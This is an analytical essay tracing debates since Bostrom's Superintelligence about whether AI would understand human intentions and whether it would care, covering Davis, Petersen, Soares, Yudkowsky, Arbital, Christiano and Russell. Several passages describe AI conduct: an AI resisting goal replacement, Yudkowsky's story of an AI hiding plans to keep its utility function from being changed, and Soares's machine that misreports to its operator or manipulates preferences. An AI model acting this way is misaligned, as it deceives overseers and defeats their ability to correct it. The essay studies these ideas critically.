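One member of the group thought he could write a safe goal in a sentence. He would tell the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or otherwise stopping the world from going on as usual. He argued that any perverse way of obeying would break the condition, and that an AI that couldn't understand the condition couldn't understand "ten paperclips" either. He realised that nobody programs goals in English, but thought that whoever could specify the paperclips could specify the rest. The rest is much harder to specify, because every action disturbs the world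 a little and somebody has to define which disturbances count. Bostrom thought modest goals of this kind were easier to write than ambitious ones, but he warned that a bad measure of the AI's impact on the world would lead to bad trade-offs.

### Writing "happiness" in code

Chapter 9 covers ways of choosing what a superintelligence wants. The most straightforward is *direct specification*, in which people write out the rules or values themselves. Bostrom thought the obstacles to this might be impossible to overcome, because people would have to decide what they wanted and then express it in code.

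Bostrom used the first of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human being or to allow harm through inaction, to show how hard it is to write rules for machines. If the law means that the robot should minimise the probability of harm, the other laws never come into play, because there is always some action that changes that probability by a microscopic amount. Programmers would also have to settle whether stopping a sadist from tormenting his victim harms the sadist. Human laws are vague too, but judges and juries apply common sense and decency, and ignore readings that the lawgivers obviously didn't want. He doubted that people could write a detailed set of rules for every circumstance and get it right the first time.

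The comparison with judges resembles the Golem Genie, since it suggests that a machine applying the rules would lack whatever the judge supplies. But common sense and decency are different. A machine might lack the common sense to see which reading the lawgivers wanted, or it might see this but lack the decency to choose that reading. Bostrom left this open in chapter 9.

Bostrom argued that a goal can be easy to name but hard to program. To make a machine maximise pleasure minus pain, a programmer has to define how it should recognise pleasure, which may require solving old problems in the philosophy of mind, and then translate that definition into a programming language. A small error in either step may lead the machine to fill the universe with computations that fit its definition of pleasure but feel nothing.

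In chapter 12, Bostrom returned to the problem he had postponed. Programming languages don't have "happiness" as a basic term, so somebody must define it. Defining it by other human concepts, such as enjoyment or human nature, doesn't solve the problem, because those concepts need definitions too. Bostrom wrote that the definition must "bottom out" in terms of the programming language, and ultimately in mathematical operators and the addresses of memory registers. He thought people underestimate this task for the same reason they underestimate vision. Finding the pepper jar in the kitchen feels effortless, but the brain has to reconstruct a three-dimensional room from noisy nerve signals.

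Bostrom thought hand-coding might work for a goal as simple as calculating the digits of pi. But he thought a complete hand-written goal for any plausible human value was "hopelessly out of reach" in a machine meant to become superintelligent and act freely in the world.

This is a very pessimistic Specification claim. It assumes that when the programmers set the machine's goal, the machine has no concept of happiness they could use, so they have to start from operators and memory addresses. Later in the chapter, Bostrom wrote that a seed AI is like a blank slate on which programmers can inscribe whatever structures they find helpful. If a machine had already learned what people mean by happiness, the programmers might not need to define the word, though they would still need a way to make the goal refer to what the machine had learned.

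### Too early or too late

Chapter 12 begins with that difficulty, which Bostrom called the *value-loading problem*. While the machine is unintelligent, it might be unable to understand or even represent any human value. Once it is superintelligent, it may resist anyone who tries to change its goal. This is a pessimistic Timing claim, but a rather loose one, because it describes only the beginning and end of the machine's development. In between, the machine might understand people well enough and still let them change its goal.

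Bostrom considered a method called *motivational scaffolding*, in which programmers give the seed AI a simple temporary goal, let it develop better concepts, and then replace that goal with the one they want. The danger is that the AI will defend the temporary goal. The method depends on a period when the AI is still safe but can represent the values the programmers want to install. Bostrom suggested holding its development at that stage, perhaps by stunting its talent for strategy and scheming more than its other abilities. He also suggested that the temporary goal include welcoming changes from the programmers. The method resembles one Legg had proposed to Yudkowsky in 2008, when he said that people could open up a machine's "brain" and find its models of kindness there.

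Bostrom saw two drawbacks. The AI might become too powerful before its goal is replaced, and a human-level AI might have an architecture that its makers can't easily read or alter. In that case, installing the right goal in it might not be much easier than installing it in a primitive AI.

Elsewhere in the chapter, Bostrom warned that people can't put off the value-loading problem until the AI has "enough reason to easily understand our intentions". He argued that an AI that isn't already friendly by the time it can reflect on its own agency will resist later attempts to make it friendly.

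In *Superintelligence 20*, the notes for a later meeting of the same reading group, the organiser asked why we couldn't build an AI clever enough to understand human values before switching it on, since an AI resists new goals only when it is running on old ones. The organiser guessed that Bostrom would answer that the AI has to interact with the world for a while to acquire the concepts, because it needs knowledge more than raw intelligence and can't get that knowledge while it is switched off. This is plausible for the seed AI that Bostrom described, but it wouldn't rule out a machine that learned its concepts from a body of text before anyone gave it a goal.

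The same notes mention a proposal for using a question-answering system that grasped human concepts. People could ask it which action would best advance any goal they could state in ordinary language. The organiser added that this wasn't necessarily safe.

### The letter in the envelope

Bostrom seems to have had most hope for *value learning*. In his example, someone writes down some values, seals them in an envelope, and builds an agent of roughly human intelligence whose goal is to realise the values in the letter as fully as possible. The agent doesn't know what the letter says, but it can guess that the letter is more likely to be about reducing injustice than about covering lakes with plastic bags. As it learns more, its beliefs about what the goal requires change, but the goal stays the same.

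Bostrom gave a formula for this. The machine chooses the action *y* that makes the following sum as large as possible:

Σ over worlds *w* of P(*w* | *E*, *y*) × [ Σ over utility functions *U* of *U*(*w*) × P(*V*(*U*) | *w*) ]

The first probability is the chance that the world turns out as *w*, given the evidence *E* and the action. The part in brackets is the value of that world, averaged over every utility function that might be the right one. *V* is the criterion for being the right one, and in the example the right utility function is the one the letter describes.

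To illustrate with invented numbers, say the agent is 70% sure that the letter asks it to reduce injustice and 30% sure that it asks for the highest returns to shareholders. If the agent acts without reading the letter, it scores 100 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, so fighting injustice averages 70 and pursuing shareholder returns averages 30. If opening the envelope first takes a little time but still lets the agent score 95 whatever the letter says, the agent opens it. It would skip the letter only if it were already more than 95% sure what it says. While it is unsure, it also has a reason not to do anything drastic and irreversible.

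The machine can therefore start with a poor understanding of people, because its goal gives it a reason to improve that understanding. The programmers don't have to write down the values, but they do have to define *V*. Bostrom pointed out that even a goal that refers to a letter can go wrong. If the goal doesn't specify the time at which it refers to the envelope, the AI might replace the letter with one whose values are easier to realize, such as that every integer should have a larger integer.

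He also worried that, even with the right letter and a goal tied to it, the AI "might not interpret the descriptions the way we intended". Taken alone, that would be a pessimistic Understanding claim, but he evidently saw how it might sound and corrected it in the next paragraph. Ensuring that the AI can understand human intentions is not so much the difficulty, he explained, since "A superintelligence should easily develop such understanding." An AI could know exactly what people meant and be indifferent to it. His statement about understanding here is plainer than the famous one in chapter 8, which is hedged with "may".

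The best evidence for Bostrom's view on timing is his statement that, for safety, the right motivation should ideally go into the seed AI before it can fully represent human concepts or understand human intentions. The AI would then have to keep the same goal as it developed from below human level to superintelligence and its whole picture of the world changed. Its understanding of that goal would also have to improve in a benign way. Bostrom didn't know how to achieve this.

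Bostrom was recommending an order of events here. He didn't predict that no machine could understand people early, and the recommendation would have little point if machines could never understand people before becoming dangerous. But someone who follows it has to write a goal for a machine that can't yet grasp what the goal is about, without the help that a machine with that understanding could offer.

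### An AI that knows what "morally right" means

In chapter 13, Bostrom discussed what goal to give a superintelligence. He had already described an approach in chapter 9 that he called *indirect normativity*, in which people specify a way of arriving at a standard and leave the machine to follow it. For example, the goal might be to achieve whatever people would have wished for if they had thought about the matter long and hard. This leaves much of the intellectual work to the superintelligence.

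One proposal, which Bostrom called moral rightness, tells the AI to do what is morally right. People may not know what that is, but a much more intelligent AI might find out. Bostrom suggested that the AI could use a general ability to understand natural language to work out what we mean by "morally right". If no suitable moral truths exist, the AI would either fall back on humanity's extrapolated volition, a scheme Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, or shut itself down.

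This is the most optimistic Bostrom gets about specification in the book, since the programmers wouldn't have to spell out morality in operators and memory addresses. They could rely on the meaning of a phrase and on a machine that understands it. But the machine needs real competence in language, and it also has to be motivated to follow what the phrase means, which, according to chapter 12, competence doesn't guarantee. The order of events matters too. Either the machine learns the language before the programmers set the goal, as in scaffolding, or the goal refers from the start to a meaning that the machine will only grasp later, as with the sealed letter.

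Chapter 12, on the impossibility of coding "happiness", reads as though the machine's understanding plays no part in setting its goal, but in chapter 13 it does. Bostrom was already open to this in chapter 8. Just after his example of an AI that makes people happy by implanting electrodes in their brains, he wrote that the idea of an AI that does "what we meant" deserved further exploration.

### Davis: if it understands, why won't it obey?

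Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, reviewed the book in October 2014 in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis 2014). He praised the first three chapters but disliked most of what followed. In particular, he rejected what he took to be Bostrom's belief that intelligence is more or less easy to achieve while an ethical point of view is really hard.

The passage about memory registers reminded Davis of arguments from the 1960s against machine intelligence, when people asked how manipulating registers could produce something as complicated as a mind. He also thought the comparison with vision worked against Bostrom. Vision is a central problem of AI, and Bostrom assumed that researchers would solve it, so Davis asked why Bostrom did not assume the same for ethics.

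Davis thought that understanding human ethics was one of the easier problems in AI, and that a dangerous machine would need to have solved it. He argued that Bostrom's superintelligence is a master manipulator, and that seeming completely amoral puts a manipulator at a great disadvantage. Once the machine understood human morality, Davis could see no remaining technical obstacle to making it behave morally.

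Davis proposed that programmers choose some admirable people who are now dead, so that the AI can't manipulate them, and let the AI read their biographies. The programmers would then tell it not to do anything that most of these people would have seriously disapproved of. Davis claimed that this would stop the AI from exterminating or enslaving anyone, but not that it was a good moral theory.

Bostrom thought a superintelligence would understand people easily, so Davis's premise about understanding isn't really an objection to him. They disagree about whether understanding would lead to obedience. Bensinger replied for MIRI in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, repeating that a person can learn a stranger's motives without coming to share them. He then applied Bostrom's dilemma to a version of Davis's plan in which the AI does what Gandhi would have wanted. If the programmers write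 this instruction before the seed AI exists, they have to define "Gandhi" and "preference" themselves. If they wait and get the AI to help, they need some reason to trust its answers, so they must already have given it simpler safeguards.

MIRI also replied that a blind AI could perhaps solve vision for us, and that we could easily check whether its programs worked. It argued that progress in ethics is much harder to check, because people disagree about the answers and a machine with bad ethics can be just as powerful as one with good ethics. This seems right about moral progress, but it is less convincing against Davis's modest standard, since most people who are shown a plan can tell whether it involves enslaving them.

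Davis admitted that his method was impossible until an AI had a very powerful understanding, but said the same was true of all Bostrom's solutions. That isn't quite fair, because the agent with the envelope can be given its goal while its understanding is still poor. Davis's agent has to understand an English instruction as he meant it, so his method needs a period when the AI understands enough to do this and it isn't yet too late to instruct it. Bostrom wasn't sure there would be such a period.

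Other readers raised problems with relying on the views of dead people. One member of the reading group pointed out that the AI might rewrite the biographies. A contributor to the EA Forum rather liked the proposal, but suspected in *Comments on Ernest Davis's comments on Bostrom's Superintelligence* that an AI might find it very hard to work out what dead people would have thought of new technologies, and that taking over an economy might be easier. In that case, people would have an AI capable of taking over an economy before they had the safeguard.

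### Petersen: learning a goal is already reasoning about it

The philosopher Steve Petersen raised another objection in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016). He accepted that nobody could write a complex goal by hand, but argued that this was a reason for hope.

Bostrom pointed out that even "maximise paperclips" is a complex goal. It doesn't specify whether staples count, or paperclips 20 nanometres long, or ones so flimsy that they snap when touched. It also doesn't specify whether paperclips count if no paper is left to clip because the machine has turned all the paper and people into paperclips. Programmers can't answer every such question in advance, so the machine will have to work out for itself what its goal is.

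Learning a final goal seems impossible. If the machine adjusts its goal for a reason, the standard behind that reason was already its real final goal. If it adjusts the goal for no reason, the change is random and the machine has learned nothing. Petersen answered that people do seem to learn what they really want, as Scrooge does, by making their vague aims, their beliefs and their plans fit together better. He thought Bostrom's formula for value learning described this sort of reasoning.

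The rest of the argument tries to get from coherence to ethics. A coherent agent has to cooperate with its future selves, and software that can copy, split and rewrite itself will find no sharp line between a future self and a descendant. Petersen then applied this reasoning to the machine's origins. If the machine directs its successors towards its goals, it should see that its human designers directed it towards theirs, and that those goals are at least highly relevant to what its own goal is. The designers also had predecessors and neighbours with their own goals. Petersen thought that a machine that made all of these goals fit together would be doing something very like ethics, and that a paperclip maximiser would therefore conclude that people wanted *useful* paperclips.

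If this is right, a machine that knows what humans intend but does not care is less stable than it looks. A machine with an unfinished goal can't treat human intentions as irrelevant, because it needs them to find out what it is supposed to do.

The weak point is the claim that the machine must give its designers' goals this role. Petersen conceded that a thoroughly coherent Caligula, who wants to maximize suffering, seems possible. A machine could coherently settle what counts as a paperclip by choosing whichever answer is simplest or yields the highest count, without considering its designers. Bostrom's formula doesn't help Petersen much, because the criterion *V* stays fixed, and what the machine learns depends on what *V* refers to. If *V* refers to human intentions, the programmers have already done the hard part. Petersen could answer that any criterion will be vague and need interpreting,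 which is probably true, but the machine would still need a reason to interpret it as we would.

He acknowledged that his argument doesn't cover machines with goals so simple that they don't have to be learned, such as making an exactly specified metal shape. He put the chance that a superintelligence would automatically be ethical at about 30%, and agreed with Bostrom that people should proceed very carefully.

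### The 2025 quarrel over one sentence

In his November 2025 essay "Varieties of Doom", John David Pressman wrote that, contrary to Bostrom, AIs will probably understand what we mean by our goals before they are superintelligent. As evidence of Bostrom's view, he quoted the answer to the imagined protest, where Bostrom writes that the AI may indeed understand what we meant.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, at first thought this was a typo. The bullet seemed to be criticizing Bostrom for saying that AIs wouldn't understand human intent, but it quoted him saying that they would. People in the discussion consulted Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, whose answers supported Habryka's reading.

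Pressman used "understand" in a wider sense. If a system ends up with a different goal from the one someone obviously meant to give it, he thought it had failed to understand them when it mattered, even if it works out what they meant later. One critic replied that this was like saying a computer misunderstands you when you make a syntax error. Pressman thought a compiler was the wrong comparison, because only a mind that understands natural language could have a proper concept of happiness, and people expect such a mind to infer what they meant.

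He also set out his inference in thirteen steps, which reduce to roughly the following argument. Bostrom expected programmers to give the AI the wrong goal, because they would have to write a subtle concept such as happiness as an ordinary program. A superintelligence would later have the right concept, and things would go better if its goal could refer to that concept. If people had a weaker AI that understood happiness and was *corrigible* (it let them correct it), they would use its concept and get the goal right. Since Bostrom expected them to get it wrong, he didn't expect them to have such an AI. Therefore he expected no AI to understand happiness correctly until it was superintelligent.

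The weakest step is the assumption that people who had such an AI would use its concept. Another commenter replied, "If you can use it." Pressman seems to have noticed the gap, because in the eleventh step he allowed for an AI that understands but is "otherwise not able to be used". By the thirteenth step he had dropped that possibility and was treating a lack of *usable* understanding as a lack of understanding.

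*Superintelligence* also contains evidence against the conclusion. The agent in Bostrom's envelope example has human-level intelligence and can already make sensible guesses about what people value. His scaffolding proposal requires an AI that can represent human values while its makers still control it. He worried that a human-level AI would be opaque and hard to alter, which would make it difficult for people to use the concepts it had. He had similar doubts about a scheme in which a detector would search the AI's model of the world for other superintelligences and extract their preferences, since people might have to build the detector before they knew how the AI would represent anything.

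Pressman allowed that Bostrom might have treated the use of the machine's concepts as a secondary difficulty, perhaps somewhere in the book, but said he wasn't going to reread the whole thing. Bostrom does treat it that way, in the two pages on scaffolding.

Still, those two pages show only that Bostrom thought it possible for a machine to understand early. He never said how likely this was, and much of the book suggests that he wasn't counting on it. He thought a human-level AI could quickly become a superintelligence, which would leave little time to use its concepts. The programmers he describes build their definition of happiness up from memory registers. In chapter 9 he suggested that the opacity of some neural networks might be a reason to avoid them. So Pressman had good grounds for a weaker conclusion, that Bostrom expected programmers would normally have no usable concept of happiness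 when they needed one. This combines a Timing claim with a Specification claim, and it resembles Barnett's complaint about MIRI's texts two years earlier.

Habryka was right about the sentence itself, though. It comes from a passage in which Bostrom had set the coding problem aside, and it plainly means that the AI may understand. Pressman later explained his bullet at greater length, phrase by phrase. He argued that Bostrom's machine has its goal fixed before its understanding develops, and that neural networks now provide good enough concepts in time to specify the goal. Habryka replied that he thought this made sense, or at least that he could see roughly what the argument was, but that he would need much longer to check it against the book.

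Pressman said that careless training on such concepts would definitely give bad results, and that he regularly argued with people who expected AIs to turn out well by default. He thought the task had gone from one nobody could imagine doing, even in principle, to one that was "merely tricky". A commenter who defended Bostrom accepted that AIs might understand human values early, but thought this would contradict Bostrom only if training such an AI also made it care about those values.

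## What did researchers and popular authors say between 2014 and 2019?

MIRI's researchers soon put Bostrom's answer to the imagined protest into their technical papers. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) supposed that people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer by destroying the cancerous cells without harming the patient. That goal does not rule out stealing resources, wrecking the biosphere with robotic laboratories or kidnapping people to experiment on. Soares then made a Caring claim, that even a system smart enough to work out what its makers intended "is not compelled to act accordingly". He gave the example, also raised in the discussion of Loosemore's post, of people who understand evolution and use contraceptives anyway.

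In his abstract, he emphasized a different point, that a superintelligent machine will act as programmed and that the program may fit human intentions poorly. This is a Specification claim, and he didn't say there whether he expected the machine to understand people. The paper came out again as a book chapter in 2018, with a new abstract in which he warned that a machine intelligent enough to understand its designers' intentions wouldn't necessarily act on them. So Soares had moved the Caring claim into the abstract four years before ChatGPT.

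Much of the paper is about why people can't write the goal down. Soares discussed Hibbard's 2001 proposal, which in effect rewards a machine for the number of human-shaped things that look happy. In ordinary life such things are about two metres tall and matter morally, but the goal includes neither fact. With invented numbers, 70 tonnes of material would make either 1,000 people of 70 kilograms each or 70 million smiling one-gram dolls, so the machine makes the dolls. Soares wrote that the problem is "not that the agent is deliberately misinterpreting its goals" but that the goals lack this information.

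Soares considered whether a machine that knew people well could supply the missing information. He first imagined a machine that learns its goal from examples that people have labelled good or bad. Its teachers might forget to include smiling dolls labelled bad. A careful machine would notice that the examples left something open and would ask, but it might spend the first week asking about wind patterns and the second about hills, and only ask whether brains matter long after the programmers had lost interest. This machine doesn't know what people find obvious, so here Soares did describe a failure of understanding. He added that a system with a good enough model of humans "may already have the data needed" to see that people care more about brains than breezes. The hard part would be "designing the system to use this information in exactly the right way".

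In his sketch of how to do that, the programmers mark off one part of the machine's world model as the model of its operator, write rules that extract the operator's preferences from that part, and let those preferences change how the machine rates outcomes. He called this a "do what I mean" design and described several ways it could fail. Suppose the operator has a friend who needs to go into hiding. The machine can take the friend to safety, or it can abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, spend the money it saved on the operator and report that all is well. If the machine judges only by what the operator observes, it will rate the second plan higher. The machine might also change the operator's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. The programmers can't simply forbid it to influence the operator, because every question it asks influences the operator.

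All these problems remain even if the machine understands its operator very well. Soares thought the ability to learn people's preferences directly would be critical in the long run, but he didn't see how researchers could make quick progress on it.

### Two claims in consecutive paragraphs

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out MIRI's research agenda. It repeats the contraceptives example and concludes that builders must deliberately construct a system to pursue the intended goals, since it isn't enough for the system to be able to figure them out. It calls the operators' intentions "a complex, vague, fuzzy, context-dependent notion" and says that writing them out in full for a machine is "implausible if not impossible, even for simple tasks".

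The Caring claim is a reply to the view that a machine that understands us will therefore behave well, and the Specification claim is a reply to the view that we know what we want and can program it. Neither claim rules out a machine that learns people's preferences and acts on them because its builders designed it to. Soares and Fallenstein compared this to recognising cats in pictures. Nobody can write a rule for it, but people can write a program that learns to do it. Their phrase "implausible if not impossible" is fair evidence that they were pessimistic about writing a goal by hand, but they were more hopeful about teaching one.

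The agenda also contains an Understanding claim, in a discussion of which research people could leave to future machines. Soares and Fallenstein thought a capable automated engineer could improve language processing even if its own linguistic abilities were poor at first. They also thought most machines with a goal would have a reason to get better at language, because that would help them model the world. On this account, machines would learn to understand people without a research project dedicated to it.

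Not everyone in the field assumed that machines would understand human intent. Mallah's (2017) survey of safety research for the Future of Life Institute listed "Rich Understanding of Human Commands" as a separate research topic.

### What the broom's program leaves out

In a talk at Stanford in May 2016, Yudkowsky explained the problem with a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse, as the sorcerer's apprentice, enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Yudkowsky imagined that the broom runs a program whose utility function is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. MIRI's *AI Alignment* contains an abridged transcript of the talk.

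Scoring the broom only on whether the cauldron is full has two problems. First, Mickey cares about much more than the cauldron. Among other things, he would take off 10 points if the workshop flooded, add 0.2 if the result was funny, and take off 1,000 or more if somebody died. Second, the broom can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full. Another bucket always makes it slightly more likely, so the broom never has a reason to stop.

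The table's penalty for flooding comes from Yudkowsky, and its probabilities come from *Edge instantiation*, a page on Arbital, a wiki where he wrote many articles about these problems.

| What the broom does | Chance that the cauldron is full | Score by the broom's function | Score by Mickey's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pours four buckets and stops | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Keeps pouring and floods the workshop | 99.99% | 0.9999 | about −9 |

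The broom gains 0.0009 points by flooding the workshop, while Mickey loses ten. Like the smile counter, the broom would still choose by its own scores even if it knew Mickey's perfectly.

In *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a talk at Google, Soares (2017) told the same story of Mickey and the broom. He divided the broom's program into a scoring function, a part that predicts the score of each action, and a search for an action with a high predicted score. He said the broom never rebels against Mickey's code and, if anything, pursues its objectives "too effectively".

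Mickey never talks to the broom in the formula, but people tend to remember cartoons better than formulas, so a listener could still easily take this for a story about misunderstanding. In the cartoon, a servant given a chore doesn't know when to stop, which looks like missing the point. Arbital's version begins with someone who "instructs" an agent to add water, and contrasts the flood with what that person "had in mind". Soares suggested that the broom might pour more in case "fullness" requires the water to stand slightly above the brim, which is a doubt about what a word means.

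Yudkowsky's other story in the talk, also about a treacherous turn, deals more with understanding. Programmers build an AI to produce smiles. After an upgrade, it asks whether it may inject people with heroin, and they forbid it. After another upgrade, it thinks of altering people's brains so that they make their own opiates. By then it can "model the psychology of the programmers, at least in a very crude fashion", and it realises that they don't want this and would change its utility function if they found out, so it hides the idea.

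When it is young, the AI in this story hasn't worked out that people would object to heroin. Later, but well before it is a superintelligence, it understands people crudely. That is an optimistic claim about both Understanding and Timing, but the early understanding doesn't help the programmers, because the AI uses it to deceive them. Yudkowsky said he didn't mean the story as the most likely outcome, and that the AIs of 2016 were far from able to realise that they had programmers who might edit them.

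In the talk, he made a very strong Specification claim, that even with a computer of unlimited power he couldn't write the program that would make it a nice AI. Researchers couldn't even write a utility function for "do nothing", which they would need for a button that suspends the machine.

Soares addressed the question of language in a footnote to the published text, so his audience at Google may not have heard his answer. He wrote that people often suggest vague instructions in English will be enough, because a machine smarter than humans will probably understand English. He replied, much as Bensinger had in 2013, that nothing makes the machine's knowledge of language "leak out" and change its objective.

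He also gave a reason why world models and objectives improve so differently. A machine whose world model is wrong gets worse scores, so it has an incentive to fix the model, and its false beliefs also limit the damage it can do. A machine with a slightly wrong objective gets excellent scores by that objective, so it has no incentive to correct the mistake, and the mistake doesn't make it less effective. This is probably the best argument from these years for expecting a machine to understand what people want before it cares about it. The argument assumes that the machine's builders train or program the two parts separately enough for one to be right while the other is wrong, an assumption Loosemore had attacked.

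Soares wrote that specifying everything people value by hand was even more hopeless than specifying what a cat looks like, but that a system might plausibly learn "the relevant concept of 'value'". He worried more about whether the machine would pursue the concept its trainers had in mind. Natural selection shaped brains strictly for passing on genes, yet it produced people who want love, beauty and good food. He wanted methods for looking inside a machine to check what it was actually pursuing, much as Legg had suggested to Yudkowsky in 2008.

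### How to say "strawberry"

Arbital's articles divided the problem more finely than the talks did. *Value identification problem* covers how to specify good outcomes to an advanced agent and distinguish them from bad ones. One subproblem is how to say "strawberry" to an AI so that it brings you real strawberries and not plastic ones.

Yudkowsky's *Goal-concept identification* (2016) considered only the problem of getting an AI to identify what its goal refers to, such as a strawberry, and set aside other failures, such as an AI that mugs people for their fruit. His *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* (2016) explained one reason why teaching an AI even the concept of a strawberry is difficult. When a teacher holds up strawberries in front of a webcam, the AI receives patterns of pixels. The teacher means that the object causing the pixels is a strawberry, but the lesson fits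 equally well with the idea that the pattern itself is a strawberry. Under the second interpretation, a good photograph would count as a strawberry.

As in *Magical Categories*, the difficulty is getting the right concept into the AI's goal, though words like "say" and "communicate" make it sound like teaching the AI a language. A machine could know from reading exactly what people mean by "strawberry" and still have a goal about pixels.

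Arbital's *Do-What-I-Mean hierarchy* treats understanding as something that designers might choose to limit. It ranks AIs by how well they model what their users want. The lowest has no understanding of human intentions. If you tell it to cure cancer, you may have to veto a plan that removes the cancer and kills the patient, because it doesn't know that you would object. The next has a general notion of human health and proposes sealing the blood vessels it cuts. An AI at a higher level can read online writing, build a model of human psychology and guess that you want the cancer cured because you care about the patient. The top level is extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky described in 2004.

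The article also lists dangers in moving to higher levels, so the bottom level is not a prediction that AIs won't understand us, though it would look like one on its own. An accurate model of people would make it easier for the AI to deceive its programmers if something else went wrong. Users might also stop checking its plans once it guessed right 99% of the time, when they needed it to be right 99.999999% of the time. The page is undated, though the strawberry articles are from April 2016. Its claim about timing is unusually flexible, since it presents an AI that understands people from online writing as one design among several.

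Arbital's article on "fully updated deference" states the whole view most plainly. It imagines a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns what humans truly value. Such a function would probably solve the problem, because superintelligences would be "pretty darned good at collecting data". It might also be much shorter than a list of human values, since it would only have to specify how to find them. But as of 2017, according to the article, every formal proposal for one had failed immediately. In Arbital's view, a superintelligence would have the facts, but people didn't know how to define which of those facts were the goal.

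### Christiano's assistant

By this time people were using the word *alignment* for the whole subject, but they didn't all mean the same thing by it. Arbital defined it as the problem of creating AI systems "such that running them is a good idea", which covers motives, competence and knowing what is good.

In "Clarifying 'AI alignment'" (2018), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed a much narrower definition, under which an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. He compared such an AI to a human assistant who is trying hard to help. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, not know the employer's tastes, or fail to foresee a side effect, and still be aligned. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned.

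Christiano gave the example of an AI that goes out to buy apples because it thinks its user likes them, when the user prefers oranges. He counted this AI as aligned. In philosophers' terms, he read "trying to do what the user wants" *de dicto*, as a description of what the AI is aiming at. On the *de re* reading, the AI would have to be aiming at the particular thing the user wants, which is oranges. He accepted that a broader definition would be defensible, but preferred his own because he thought that mistakes about what people want were much less urgent and would probably need different techniques.

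Christiano's distinction is almost exactly the one between an Understanding claim and a Caring claim, and he drew it to keep understanding out of his definition of alignment. He allowed that AIs might not understand people well, but thought one that was really trying would usually cope. It would ask about the apples if the choice seemed important enough to justify interrupting, though it could also misjudge when to interrupt.

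In Yudkowsky's dialogues of 2001, an AI agreed at once to change its goal, but it had already transformed the Midwest. It was arguably trying to do what its programmer wanted, so Christiano's definition oddly counts it as aligned. A sincere mistake by a powerful enough machine can be as bad as indifference. Christiano could reply that a sensible assistant would ask before transforming the Midwest, but that reply relies heavily on the machine understanding enough to ask.

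### What the public read

Most people met these arguments through shorter, livelier accounts. In November 2014 Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, posted a comment on the website Edge. He said the main worry was a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". By a high-quality decision he meant one with a high expected score on a utility function that people chose, and he described human values as "(at best) very difficult to pin down".

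Russell gave a mathematical reason why a nearly right objective function isn't good enough. If the function depends on only some of the variables that a machine controls, the machine will often push the others to extreme values. In Arbital's example, a machine that maximises human safety, with no term for freedom, will drive freedom to zero, because every bit of freedom carries some risk.

Russell's argument is a Specification claim. He did not directly say whether the machine would know what people wanted, though it would need to predict the world well to make good decisions. He compared the problem to the stories of King Midas, the sorcerer's apprentice and the genie in the lamp, in which you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want. Like the stories Wiener used in 1960, these leave open whether the servant understands what the person wants.

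Yudkowsky (2015) answered Edge's question about machines that think with *The Value Loading Problem*, which used David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" to argue for what Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis. If one mind prefers a happy galactic civilisation to a universe of paperclips, he wrote, one could always describe a slightly different mind that prefers the paperclips. He was therefore willing to assume that the machine understood as much as it could.

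His Specification claim, that "we get what we programmed, but not necessarily what we wanted", followed from this, and he illustrated it with the tiny smiley faces again. He also made an unusual Timing claim, that the algorithms of 2015 were too weak to show most of the difficulties he foresaw, so nobody could test a solution on them.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the popular blog *Slate Star Codex*, published his "Superintelligence FAQ" in 2016. In his example, people tell a superintelligence to cure cancer as completely, quickly and reliably as possible, and it launches the world's nuclear missiles because there is no cancer if everyone is dead. Alexander agreed with the objection that a superintelligence would be too smart to misunderstand the command. It would know that people wouldn't like the plan, but its command didn't mention what people like. He compared this to people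 using contraceptives even though they know that evolution gave them a sex drive so that they would reproduce.

Alexander's account pairs an optimistic Understanding claim with a pessimistic Caring claim more clearly than any other public account. Yet close by he also wrote that computers do exactly what you tell them, without common sense or any attempt to interpret what the instructions meant. Anyone who remembered only that line would picture the Golem Genie. He also considered telling the machine to cure cancer in the way its programmer wants. It might then manipulate the programmer into wanting the missiles launched. Soares had feared the same failure in his "do what I mean" design.

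Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), a book for general readers, treated making a machine learn our goals, adopt them and keep them as separate problems.

Among these popular accounts, only Russell's 2017 TED talk made a plainly pessimistic Understanding claim. He described a household robot that has to feed hungry children and finds the fridge empty. It means well, but it cooks the family cat because it doesn't realise that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. However, the robot is only a domestic appliance, and Russell told the story to show that manufacturers would have a strong commercial reason to teach robots what people value, since one such incident would ruin the whole industry.

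In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell described dangerous machines that are well informed. One is asked to cure cancer and reads the entire biomedical literature within hours. Within weeks it has given tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to test its drugs. Russell blamed such outcomes on what he called the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and it pursues that objective as well as it can.

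Russell's alternative has three principles. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and it learns about them from what people do. The uncertainty gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off. In Russell's example, a robot called Robbie is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for his owner, Harriet. Robbie thinks the booking is worth somewhere between −40 and +60 to her, with every value equally likely. If he books at once, the average result is +10. If he switches himself off, it is 0. If he describes the plan and lets her switch him off when she dislikes it, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth +30 on average. The average result of asking her is therefore +18, so Robbie lets Harriet decide.

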